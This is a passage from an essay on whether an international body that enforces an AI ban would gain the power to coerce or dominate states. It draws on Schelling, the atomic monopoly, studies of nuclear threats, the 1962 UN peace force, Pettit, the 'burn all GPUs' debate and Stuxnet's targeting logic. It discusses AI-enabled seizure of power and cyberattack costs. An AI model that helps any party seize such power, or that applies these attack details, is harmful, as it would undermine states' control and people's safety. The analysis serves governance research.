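The ability to disable a non-nuclear state's AI projects implies different degrees of military power, depending on the kind of site the enforcer can destroy. If it can hit only exposed datacentres, it has no more power than Iran had in March 2026. If it can hit a guarded building once, by surprise, its power is roughly comparable to Israel's in 1981. But an enforcer that can strike a deeply buried, well-defended site as often as it likes must be able to defeat the country's air defences, so it could also wreck power stations, refineries and army bases. It then has general military supremacy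 over that state, at least in the sense of being able to paralyse it, and premise 3 holds.

Against a nuclear-armed state, the same ability to bomb defended sites at will would amount to subnuclear dominance. Very few attackers could hope to have that ability against Russia or China, whose air defences are much stronger than Iran's. An ability to disrupt only training runs, and only through insiders or hackers, would not establish even subnuclear dominance.

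Neither capability implies a strategic monopoly. An enforcer could stop every hidden AI training run in a country and still be unable to find the country's nuclear-armed submarines. It might separately gain the ability to find them, especially if its AI became far better than anyone else's, but its success in disabling datacentres would be very little evidence of this.

Nuclear weapons may protect a state's survival better than they protect its AI project. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more has the advantage. Few governments would accept a high risk of their own destruction to protect a commercial datacentre. But a government that believed its hidden project was its only defence against permanent subjection might accept that risk, and so might an enforcer that thought the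 project could kill everyone.

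## Whether the power to damage gives the power to command

An enforcer that can stop any hidden training run in a country may still have little influence over that country's taxes, trade or alliances. Governments have often defied opponents who could do them terrible harm. Those cases count against premise 4 of the supremacy argument, which is that whoever can badly hurt a state can also tell it what to do.

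### Brute force and coercion

The economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking what you want, which requires only enough strength to overcome resistance. Coercion means making someone give it to you by threatening harm they can avoid by complying.

Brute force can only achieve things that need no help from the victim. In Schelling's example, an unarmed fighter can knock a man out but needs a painful hold to make him walk to jail. Destroying a training run is brute force. An erased model stays erased whatever its owner decides, and the enforcer doesn't have to claim responsibility. But only a government can change its own tariffs, sign a treaty or call off a research programme, so an enforcer that wants any of these has to coerce it.

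For coercion to work, the government has to know what the enforcer wants and believe that refusal will bring harm. That harm must be worse for the government than the concession. The government also needs an assurance that complying will prevent or end the harm, because, as Schelling points out, a victim who will die either way has no reason to obey. NotPetya's ransom demand lacked this assurance, because paying could not bring the data back.

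Schelling's theory also explains how an enforcer might have great influence without attacking anyone. Threats work best when nobody has to carry them out. The threat of German violence made Denmark submit, and the country came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards. A victim's ability to hit back does not reduce the pain it would suffer, although it may make the enforcer less willing to attack.

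Whether damage can coerce a government depends largely on who suffers from it. When Germany bombed London in 1940, the raids terrified people in the streets, but for Churchill's government they mainly caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and making people late for work. A long blackout might likewise make a population miserable without changing its leaders' minds. Schelling judges that blockade and strategic bombing could not by themselves force a surrender in Europe in either world war. Cyberattacks, like nuclear weapons, can reach civilians before an army has been defeated, but so far they have done far less harm than the bombing that failed to force a surrender.

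### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat aims to stop someone from acting, while a compellent threat aims to make them act. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024), a draft of an article published in 2026, notes that both theory and evidence suggest compellence is harder. A compelled state has to give way, often in public and by a deadline someone else set, whereas a deterred state only has to do nothing and can claim it never meant to act.

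Forbidding a state to start a training run is deterrence, while ordering it to shut one down is compellence. Secrecy may make compellence easier, because a government that has never admitted to a project can close it without embarrassment, though the enforcer would then have to verify the closure.

In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe are poor tools for extracting concessions, and accuse advocates of nuclear superiority of ignoring this distinction. The supremacy argument may make the same mistake. An enforcer that had deterred every state from training a forbidden model might still be unable to make one of them lower its tariffs.

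### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is probably the closest historical case to an enforcer with a weapon nobody else has.

The historian David Alan Rosenberg found from declassified records that the United States had only 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Technicians needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to cause a surrender by itself. It thought the attack might even strengthen the Soviet will to fight.

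| Episode | What the United States wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| London foreign ministers' meeting, September 1945 | Soviet flexibility over Eastern Europe | The Soviet minister, Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little; the talks collapsed |
| Iran, 1946 | Withdrawal of Soviet troops | They left in May, after Iran complained to the United Nations and promised an oil concession |
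| Baruch Plan, from June 1946 | Soviet acceptance of international control over atomic energy | The Soviet Union refused and went on building a bomb |
| Berlin, 1948–1949 | An end to the Soviet blockade | Stalin lifted it after nearly 11 months, when an airlift had kept the city supplied |

Historians have found no explicit atomic threat in the surviving records of these disputes. President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have not found one. The nearest thing to a threat came in July 1948, when Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain a few weeks after Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic weapons. The atomic monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade, but fear of the bomb may have been one reason his forces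 did not shoot down the transport aircraft supplying the city.

The Baruch Plan is the episode most like AI enforcement, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and was asking its rival to give up a secret weapons project. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. The United States never made that threat, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

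Historians disagree about how much the monopoly achieved, partly because they ask different questions. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) argues that the bomb made Truman's diplomacy tougher. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) stresses how much American officials overrated its usefulness to them. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, concludes that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy* (1991) gives the nuclear balance more weight, arguing that shifts in it strongly affected both sides after the monopoly ended. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet nuclear test, though he had other reasons too.

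Nobody can know whether Stalin would have pushed further into Europe if the United States had had no bomb. The American nuclear monopoly may well have deterred something, but there is little sign that it compelled anything important. An attack was also risky, because the United States had sent most of its army home and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. The monopoly therefore shows that a country with terrible weapons can gain little obedience from them when it has few and has strong reasons not to use them. It is weaker evidence about an enforcer with many weapons that are easy to use.

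### Counting nuclear threats

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons made compellent threats more successful, using 210 such threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. In each case a state demanded a change and threatened force if the target refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

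| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger has them, non-nuclear targets only, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional military power, the importance of the issue and other influences, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also show no sign that the weapons help. The result was the same when they took arsenal sizes into account, or when they counted threats as successful despite partial compliance and up to 99 deaths.

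Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor at seizing things without destroying them, and that using them would bring a huge diplomatic backlash. A state that makes nuclear threats rarely has its own survival at stake, so its opponents doubt that it would accept these consequences. North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and did not give in to American threats, though it would have lost little by releasing the crew.

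A state that defies a threat may still be defeated, however. Iraq ignored the ultimatum to leave Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove its army out in 1991. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and the Taliban in Afghanistan also defied American demands, and American forces removed them from power. In these cases a much stronger state could not command obedience but got much of what it wanted by brute force. This took soldiers, so an enforcer that relies on cyberattacks could not have done the same.

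Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He found that in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them was more likely to prevail. He argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks. But Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that the result disappeared when they classified the crises and modelled the outcomes in other reasonable ways.

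The two sides were also measuring different things. Kroenig drew on a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85% of those crises contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow several different logics, which helps explain why results change with the cases and methods researchers choose.

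Counting successful threats ignores the size of the gains. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of a disputed prize and weak ones demand 30%. If each group succeeds half the time, the strong states gain three times as much. A count of explicit threats also misses governments that give way before anyone threatens them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this with a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds. Their findings barely changed, but influence that leaves no public trace is still hard to measure.

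Downes and Glaser object that neither side has really tested nuclear threats, since most of the threats and crises in both datasets did not involve nuclear weapons. They find only ten compellent threats to use nuclear weapons since 1945, in nine cases, and count three plausible successes. These are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the 30% success rate could easily be due to luck.

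Their explanation may be more useful than the rate. A state that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can back out early if it cares little about the dispute, so the states that remain are determined and threats against them often fail. A surprise weapon works differently because the target did not account for it and may have to reconsider. An enforcer that revealed an unknown ability to shut down banks or power grids might therefore win its first confrontation fairly easily. After that, states willing to defy it would already have decided that they could bear the damage.

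### What cyber threats have achieved

States rarely use cyberattacks to make clear demands. In a RAND report on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that coercion makes up a small part of cyber activity and is unlikely to succeed. States often work through proxies, deny responsibility and never say what they want. This protects them from retaliation but leaves the victim unsure whom to obey.

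Showing that a cyber weapon exists can make it useless. A country can parade a missile and still fire it later, but a hacker who proves that they can get into a bank alerts the bank to look for the flaw, which it can then close. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, list this among the obstacles to cyber coercion, along with limited damage and unpredictable effects. They add that coercion often fails with other tools too. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, similarly argue that an attacker who wants to retaliate may have no working cyber weapon at the time.

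Criminals have had more success. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021. The demand was clear and small compared with the company's losses, and ransomware gangs have a commercial interest in giving paying victims a working key. Governments seem to be harder to coerce. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the country's tax and customs systems were offline for weeks. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million. The government could have afforded to pay, but it refused and declared a national emergency.

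### Which of these limits would bind an AI enforcer

The main reason to doubt a nuclear threat is that carrying it out would have appalling consequences. This would hardly apply to an AI enforcer's threats. The enforcer might shut down a port's computers for three days using a few thousand dollars of computing, without killing anyone. A government could easily believe that it would do this over a minor dispute and do it again the following month.

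Better AI would also help an enforcer deal with repairs. If its models kept finding new flaws, it could reveal one to prove its power and keep others for later. Its record against hidden training runs would be some evidence of its skill. But a victim cannot inspect the flaws the enforcer keeps secret, so it may wrongly conclude that its repairs have worked and refuse to comply. The enforcer would then have to attack or back down. Disconnecting systems or controlling them manually would also weaken the threat.

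Coercion is harder to keep deniable than sabotage. An enforcer can wreck a training run anonymously, but it can't obtain a concession without telling the government who wants it. It could make the demand privately and deny it publicly. The government could then publish the demand, though it might struggle to prove who sent it.

Greater power makes it harder to assure a target that complying will end the threat. An enforcer that has been inside a country's networks cannot prove that it has left, and its ability to attack will be the same or greater after the government complies. Sechser similarly argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that strong states' threats can fail because the target expects that giving in will invite more demands. A weaker opponent is less worrying in this respect because it may not be able to press further demands.

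Demands about AI would be the most likely to succeed. Everyone would expect the enforcer to care strongly about a forbidden training run, and it could state the demand in a sentence. It could also destroy the run, so a government that expected to lose the project anyway might shut it down to avoid the damage from an attack. Few of these advantages would apply to a demand about trade or foreign policy.

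A nuclear-armed state would be harder to coerce on any issue. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, but that opportunities to do so should be rare. The attacker has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, and the rival can narrow the attacker's options by adopting a policy of early nuclear use. An enforcer with subnuclear dominance would face the same difficulty.

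An enforcer could act without making demands. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, describes how a nuclear state might change the situation on the ground because its victims are afraid to resist, as Russia did in Ukraine. The enforcer could similarly destroy a rival's chip factories and rely on its other weapons to deter retaliation. This could leave the rival permanently weaker, though it would not make the rival obey.

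### A week without payments

Suppose an enforcer can halt a country's electronic payments for a week, and demands that the country open its food market to the enforcer's farmers. Agreeing would cost the country $1 billion in total. The country's annual output is $500 billion, or about $9.6 billion a week. People would postpone some purchases and pay for others in cash, so suppose the outage would destroy about a fifth of the week's output, roughly $2 billion.

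Complying makes financial sense if it reduces the expected damage by more than the concession costs. This reduction is (*r* − *c*) × *D*, where *r* is the chance of an attack if the government refuses, *c* is the chance of one even if it complies, and *D* is the damage. A more believable threat raises *r*, and a better assurance lowers *c*.

| Situation | *r* | *c* | *D* | Expected saving | Cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
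|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat, good assurance | 80% | 10% | $2bn | $1.4bn | $1bn | Comply |
| Believable threat, poor assurance | 80% | 40% | $2bn | $0.8bn | $1bn | Refuse |
| Doubtful threat, good assurance | 40% | 10% | $2bn | $0.6bn | $1bn | Refuse |
| Preparation halves the damage | 80% | 10% | $1bn | $0.7bn | $1bn | Refuse |
| Two more demands of the same size would follow | 80% | 10% | $2bn | $1.4bn | $3bn | Refuse |
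| Enforcer can keep payments down for five weeks | 80% | 10% | $10bn | $7bn | $1bn | Comply |

Preparation could make a large difference. A strike closed Irish banks for more than six months in 1970, and people kept trading by writing one another cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept. A country where most people pay by phone would find it harder to trade without banks, but its government could prepare by storing banknotes and letting shops record card payments offline.

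The attack could also hurt the enforcer. It might spread to banks in other countries, including the enforcer's own, and it could reveal flaws that the enforcer needs to reach hidden datacentres. States that had registered their chips and admitted inspectors might stop cooperating once they saw the enforcer use its access to sell food. The target would also have a new reason to start a hidden training run, because a powerful AI of its own might be its best defence. This harm could easily outweigh the value of the concession. A government that realised this would doubt the threat, even though the attack itself would take few resources.

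A large state would therefore probably refuse, publish the demand and prepare for a week's outage. It might also put tariffs on the enforcer's exports or seize its companies' assets. A small state with little cash in circulation and an election coming might negotiate, especially if the enforcer offered something in return so that both could call the result a trade agreement. If the enforcer then asked that state to give up territory or change its government, the state would lose far more by complying than it would from a week's outage, and it would be much more likely to refuse.

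The enforcer might not have to threaten anyone. The small state's negotiators would know what the enforcer could do to their banks, and might offer better terms to avoid antagonising it. The enforcer's own negotiators might never mention the banks, or even realise why they had been offered better terms.

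## What changes when the enforcer acts under a mandate

Supporters of an international enforcer think that a legal mandate would confine it to stopping forbidden AI projects. Premise 5 of the supremacy argument is that a mandate would not remove the enforcer's power. Strategists argued over much the same question in the early 1960s, when the United States proposed disarming every country and having an international army keep them disarmed.

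### The peace force of 1962

In April 1962 American negotiators presented an outline treaty on "general and complete disarmament" to an eighteen-nation conference in Geneva. Charles Burton Marshall examines the treaty in *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the US disarmament agency. Under its terms, states would reduce their armed forces in stages until none could threaten anyone beyond its borders. They would keep troops for internal order and supply others to a United Nations Peace Force, which would grow as national armies shrank. Observers at ports, railway centres, river crossings and air bases would report military movements, and inspectors would look for hidden weapons.

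The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield edited a 1963 special issue of *International Organization* on such forces. He writes in his *Foreword* that no state would be able to challenge the force by the end of the third stage, and that this amounts to limited world government "without labeling it that". He suspects that the plan's sponsors had not fully grasped what they were proposing. They had not at first explained who would serve in the force, who would command it or where its bases would be, even though a country might be able to seize any base on its own soil.

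Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, had already complained that serious thinking about arms control had barely started. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in the same month as the American outline, he argued that an international force stronger than any combination of national armies would be a world government, whatever its name in the treaty.

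Schelling thought the hardest case for the force would be a major country that openly began to rearm but had attacked nobody. Few people would believe a threat to destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Guarding its borders would not stop its factories, and a blockade would work only if it depended on imports. The force might do better to land paratroops who could paralyse the government and halt the rearmament. But Schelling raised what is essentially the supremacy argument, with paratroops in place of AI. Such landings would give the force a bloodless way to take over national governments, and they might require a speed and secrecy that left no time for political safeguards.

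### Too weak to rule?

A force could in principle be strong enough to stop rearmament but too weak to rule. Suppose ten industrial countries could each raise 100,000 soldiers at short notice, and the international force has 250,000. If numbers alone decided battles, the force could defeat any one or two of these countries, but three together would outnumber it. It could therefore stop one country from rearming while the others stood aside, but it would lose if it tried to rule all ten.

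This safeguard depends on the other countries noticing an abuse and joining forces in time. It would also fail if several countries rearmed together, because the force would then be too weak for its proper job. The American outline required a stronger force, one that no state could challenge. Marshall thought this also meant that no state should be able to cripple the force by withholding supplies or facilities. He therefore rejected a suggestion that states keep their arms industries and run them as the force's agents. On his reading, members would have lost one of their main ways to restrain a force that met the outline's standard.

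The enforcer's weapons also mattered. Some supporters of nuclear disarmament, including Max Lerner and John Strachey, wanted a world nuclear force to police the disarmed countries. *A Reply to Mr. Waskow* (Kecskemeti, 1963) continued a dispute that began with Kecskemeti's criticism of their proposals. A nuclear-armed force could do as much damage to ten disarmed countries as to one, so their numbers would protect them much less than against a conventionally armed force. Schelling's doubt about whether anyone would believe the force's threats would still apply.

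Proposals differed on where to base the force. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1960), Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed to limit any country's citizens to 3% of the force. They would have barred citizens of the twelve most populous countries from the top command and kept bases out of those countries. They would have put the main bases on easily defended islands or peninsulas, and Sohn later suggested Iceland, Malta and Ceylon, among others. Marshall saw no evidence that such a scheme would work. He thought it more practical to station the force inside the large industrial countries, an idea he credits to Schelling. Troops there could reach an arms factory quickly, whereas troops on a distant island would have to invade a country to stop its rearmament. But the host country could surround troops on its territory, so they would be easier to seize than troops on an island.

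Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) begins with a warning not to expect an ideal strategy for the force, since the existing powers found it hard enough to devise their own. Marshall cites Schelling's argument that any force that was more than ceremonial would need a strategy, and that governments would fight over it because it would shape world politics. Schelling also observed that some contingencies were too sensitive for NATO to plan for openly. This problem would be worse for an international force, which would have to plan attacks on its own members.

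It was also uncertain whether the soldiers would obey. Henry Dicks, a psychiatrist who also contributed to the special issue, imagined a force inspired by zeal for peace and suggested the Gurkhas and the French Foreign Legion as models. Marshall thought both were poor models, noting that France had disbanded some of the Legion's paratroop battalions in 1961 because they might mutiny, and that commanders lose their power when troops stop obeying. He saw this as a practical difficulty, but it also protects against tyranny, since soldiers may refuse an order to overthrow a harmless government. An enforcer that used AI to break into computers might need only a few hundred people, whom its leaders could choose for their obedience. The AI models might refuse some orders, but only if their developers had trained them to and nobody had since removed that training.

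### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. His best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never punish the slave, but he could at any time, so the slave has to keep watching his mood. Flattering the master makes punishment less likely but doesn't make the slave any freer.

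Pettit applies the idea to states as well as people. If an enforcer could shut down a small country's payments at will, then on his account it dominates that country, even if it never uses this power and its directors are entirely decent. When the country's negotiators offer better terms without being asked, they are behaving rather like the slave who flatters his master.

But Pettit does not think all power is domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it back that evening, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set and can change. By the same reasoning, if states reliably controlled an enforcer, it would not dominate them, however much damage it could do.

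The best argument for a mandate is that it could free the states being policed from depending on the enforcer's goodwill. To do that, it must meet a demanding test: states have to be able to stop the enforcer without its cooperation. If the enforcer interprets its own mandate and no one can overrule it, the states it polices still depend on its goodwill.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit asks for too much. They argue that a power reduces people's freedom according to how likely its holder is to use it. On their view, a mandate that made abuse very unlikely would remove most of the problem, even if the capability stayed the same. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any group strong enough to restrain a ruler could also join together to oppress someone else. If the United States and China could jointly stop an enforcer, for example, they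 could also agree to use it against a smaller country. A council of great powers might therefore protect its own members well but leave everyone else about as vulnerable as before.

### May, will and can

An enforcer's mandate defines what it may legally do. Its likely behavior depends on the people in charge, what they stand to gain, and who would notice or punish an abuse. Its capabilities depend on its models, its access to other countries' systems and any armed forces it commands. General military supremacy is a matter of these capabilities. Domination also depends on whether anyone can stop the enforcer.

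Enforcers have gone beyond their mandates before, using access or military force authorised for a narrow purpose to serve a broader one. The *Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN agency's knowledge. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China objected that this went well beyond the resolution.

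A good mandate can still make abuse less likely, because it gives staff grounds to refuse an order and gives other governments an agreed limit to defend. But an AI ban might have to last for decades, and small annual risks add up. The table assumes that the chance of a serious abuse is the same every year and that the years are independent.

| Chance of serious abuse in a year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
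|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a real enforcer. But the top and bottom rows differ so much that it would be wrong to dismiss a mandate just because it leaves the capability in place.

### "Burn all GPUs"

AI researchers took up the question again in a dispute about what they call a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first group to build a very powerful AI it can control must use it to prevent everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the world's AI chips. He offers this as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be, but he does not recommend doing it, because machines able to hunt down every GPU would be needlessly hard to make safe.

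If that estimate is about right, it gives the supremacy argument considerable support. A system that could find and destroy GPUs in every country, including those on military bases, could probably destroy most other electronic equipment too. But Yudkowsky was describing a developer acting alone. An enforcer with the cooperation of most governments and a register of their chips would need much less power to do the same job.

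Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had criticised such plans earlier that year. He accepts that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that the world must not let reckless projects continue, but he objects to a developer planning to shut down its rivals by force. He thinks such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals would hear of it from former employees and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Other institutions would stop cooperating with the developer, and its own staff might come to distrust one another. Once the developer had a powerful AI, it would also feel pressure to act before its rivals could defend themselves.

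Critch also thinks the developer does not need to use force. A company on the way to building a very powerful AI would probably develop other alarming capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who might then support regulation. He does want humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he does not want AI developers to plan to build them. His proposal therefore keeps the disabling capability but gives it to someone other than the developer.

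In a second post, Critch argued that it would be safer for many institutions and states to bring about the same outcome gradually. He described one possibility, an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this was no less frightening than his own example, only vaguer. He asked who would control the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence countries would face if they refused to take part, and how anyone could be sure the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are.

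Yudkowsky is right about the capability, because a network that can disable any computer meeting its criteria for danger can disable a bank's computers if someone changes those criteria. Critch has the better case on how others would react. States that jointly built such a network over several years could see what was happening, argue about the controls and leave if they were dissatisfied. They would have no such chance with a company that acted overnight. So a mandate could make resistance less likely, even if the finished system was just as powerful.

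Other readers of Critch's post disagreed about whether there would be time for any of this. One argued that extra procedures could slow down the most careful developer and let a reckless one finish first. Another gave planned pivotal acts only about a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution, and traced the disagreement to whether AI abilities will jump suddenly and how likely disaster is if nobody acts. The first of these affects how strict a mandate can be. If the enforcer has months of warning, a council can vote on each operation. If it has days, the council may have to give it standing permission to attack, a difficulty Schelling had foreseen with his paratroops. Such permission removes much of the control that Pettit's test requires.

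### An AI monopoly without an army

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider giving a single international body control of the most advanced AI. Their model is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the basis for the Baruch Plan. The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, because inspecting rival national programmes would never give enough security. An AI monopoly might likewise control the supply of advanced chips. Its monitoring could be less intrusive because it would not have to examine every state's training runs to decide which were legitimate.

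Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a body might seize power itself, or that a few states might capture it and exclude the rest, but they offer two reasons for hope. First, a scientific agency with nuclear materials would have no means of delivering a warhead, and an AI monopoly might similarly lack the "kinetic infrastructure" to become a global hegemon. Second, if the monopoly's datacentres were in a vulnerable place, any major power could threaten them with a conventional strike and so hold a "killswitch" over the monopoly's development work. They also discuss keys that would let major powers block a training run.

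The warhead comparison works poorly for cyberattacks because they often need only a network connection rather than a missile or an aircraft. The monopoly would already have the world's most capable models, which would give it much of a cyber weapon, since hacking skill seems to grow with general programming ability.

The lack of an army would still limit the body, especially against a large, well-prepared country. The body could not bomb a buried site, occupy a capital or remove a government that defied it. But this limit would disappear if a state with its own army gained control of the monopoly. The United States, for instance, would then have the monopoly's models as well as its own bombers.

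### What a missile could still stop

The main datacentre's vulnerability is a better safeguard against the monopoly's future abilities than its present ones. A strike there could stop the body from training a more powerful model, which would matter a lot if its lead was still growing. But the body could keep copies of its finished models elsewhere and run them on rented computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the simulated Zero Energy network cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at that price. Real networks with active defenders would cost more to attack, but the attacks would not require the datacentre where the model was trained. Any footholds the body had already gained in other countries' networks would also survive the strike.

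The threat of a strike would work best against an open bid for world power. It would be much less believable as a response to a two-day failure of a rival's ports, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. A state would also hesitate to destroy a body that was preventing others from building dangerous AI. The monopoly could therefore abuse its power in small ways without much fear of missiles. But a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have an obvious reason to destroy the site, and could claim to be resisting tyranny.

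Small countries would have no killswitch unless a major power used one on their behalf. In Pettit's terms, they might exchange dependence on the enforcer for dependence on whoever could bomb it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues want the site to be exposed to attack, whereas Clark and Sohn wanted bases that were easy to defend. These aims are partly compatible, since a small island with no air defences might be hard for troops to seize but easy for missiles to hit. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report instead proposed spreading the dangerous plants among several countries so that none could gain too much by seizing those on its own territory. Spreading AI datacentres across several countries would offer similar protection against seizure, but a state would have to hit all of them to stop the monopoly's training.

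The members could forbid the monopoly from keeping copies of its models outside the agreed sites. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a possible precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to conceal things from each other's satellites. They suggest similar wording to keep large datacentres visible and vulnerable. Extending this to models would be hard because they are far easier to hide than buildings.

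Members could not easily check the monopoly's cyber weapons either. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspecting cyber weapons, unlike counting explosives, makes them less useful. If the enforcer showed its members the flaws it planned to use against hidden datacentres, one of them might warn a cheat. If it kept the flaws secret, members could not confirm that it held only what its mandate allowed.

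### When a mandate changes what an enforcer can do

A mandate does not remove a capability the enforcer already has. An order to attack only AI datacentres leaves the enforcer with the same models and the same access to other networks, and a later order can lift the restriction. In this sense, premise 5 is right about legal limits.

A mandate can limit the capabilities an enforcer acquires. If states register their chips and admit inspectors, the enforcer has less reason to break into ministries and military networks. Members could refuse to pay for tools that attack power grids, and could insist that the enforcer delete its access to any site where it found no violation. An enforcer that relied on members for inspections, electricity and chips would also lose some of its power if they withdrew their help. These limits are worth having, but they would do much less to restrain a state that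 had built up its own hacking forces before receiving a mandate.

A mandate can also make the enforcer stronger. Members may give it the locations of their datacentres and let its inspectors inside. Most importantly, they agree not to develop frontier AI themselves. Under a plan with one sanctioned project, much of the enforcer's growing lead would come from other members obeying the same treaty that is meant to restrain the enforcer.

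That would become especially dangerous if the agreement broke down. Schelling later imagined this happening in a world without nuclear weapons. Governments would hurry to rebuild their arsenals as soon as a major war seemed likely, and the first to succeed might attack its rivals' weapons programmes and demand surrender. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, replies that powers willing to disarm would also have set up strong enforcement, with a swift conventional response to any violation. An AI agreement with a single sanctioned project would be more unequal from the start, because the enforcer would already have what Schelling's governments were racing to rebuild. If the members fell out after five years, they could cancel the mandate and recall their inspectors, but whoever held the models would keep a five-year lead.

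## Building weapons and AI models that can attack only one kind of target

A mandate cannot remove abilities that an enforcer already has, so engineers would have to narrow them. They could narrow the payload that does the damage, the access that gets it into the target, or the AI model that produces both. Payloads are the easiest to narrow, and at least one has done serious damage at its intended target without damaging other machinery.

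### How Stuxnet chose its target

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate different forms of uranium. Devices called frequency converters set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Stuxnet, a program that spread by itself between Windows computers, changed those speeds when it reached the right controllers. Natanz's controllers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably reached them through a removable drive.

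Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, a security company's analysis of the code, last revised in February 2011. Stuxnet did no sabotage until it had made a series of checks:

- The computer had to run Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers.
- The controller had to be one particular Siemens model with a particular communications card.
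- The controller's settings had to list at least 33 frequency converters from two makers, one in Finland and one in Tehran.
- The motors had to have run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days.

If everything matched, Stuxnet raised the motors' top speed to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it spent 50 minutes slowing them towards 2 hertz. It repeated this cycle and hid its changes from the operators.

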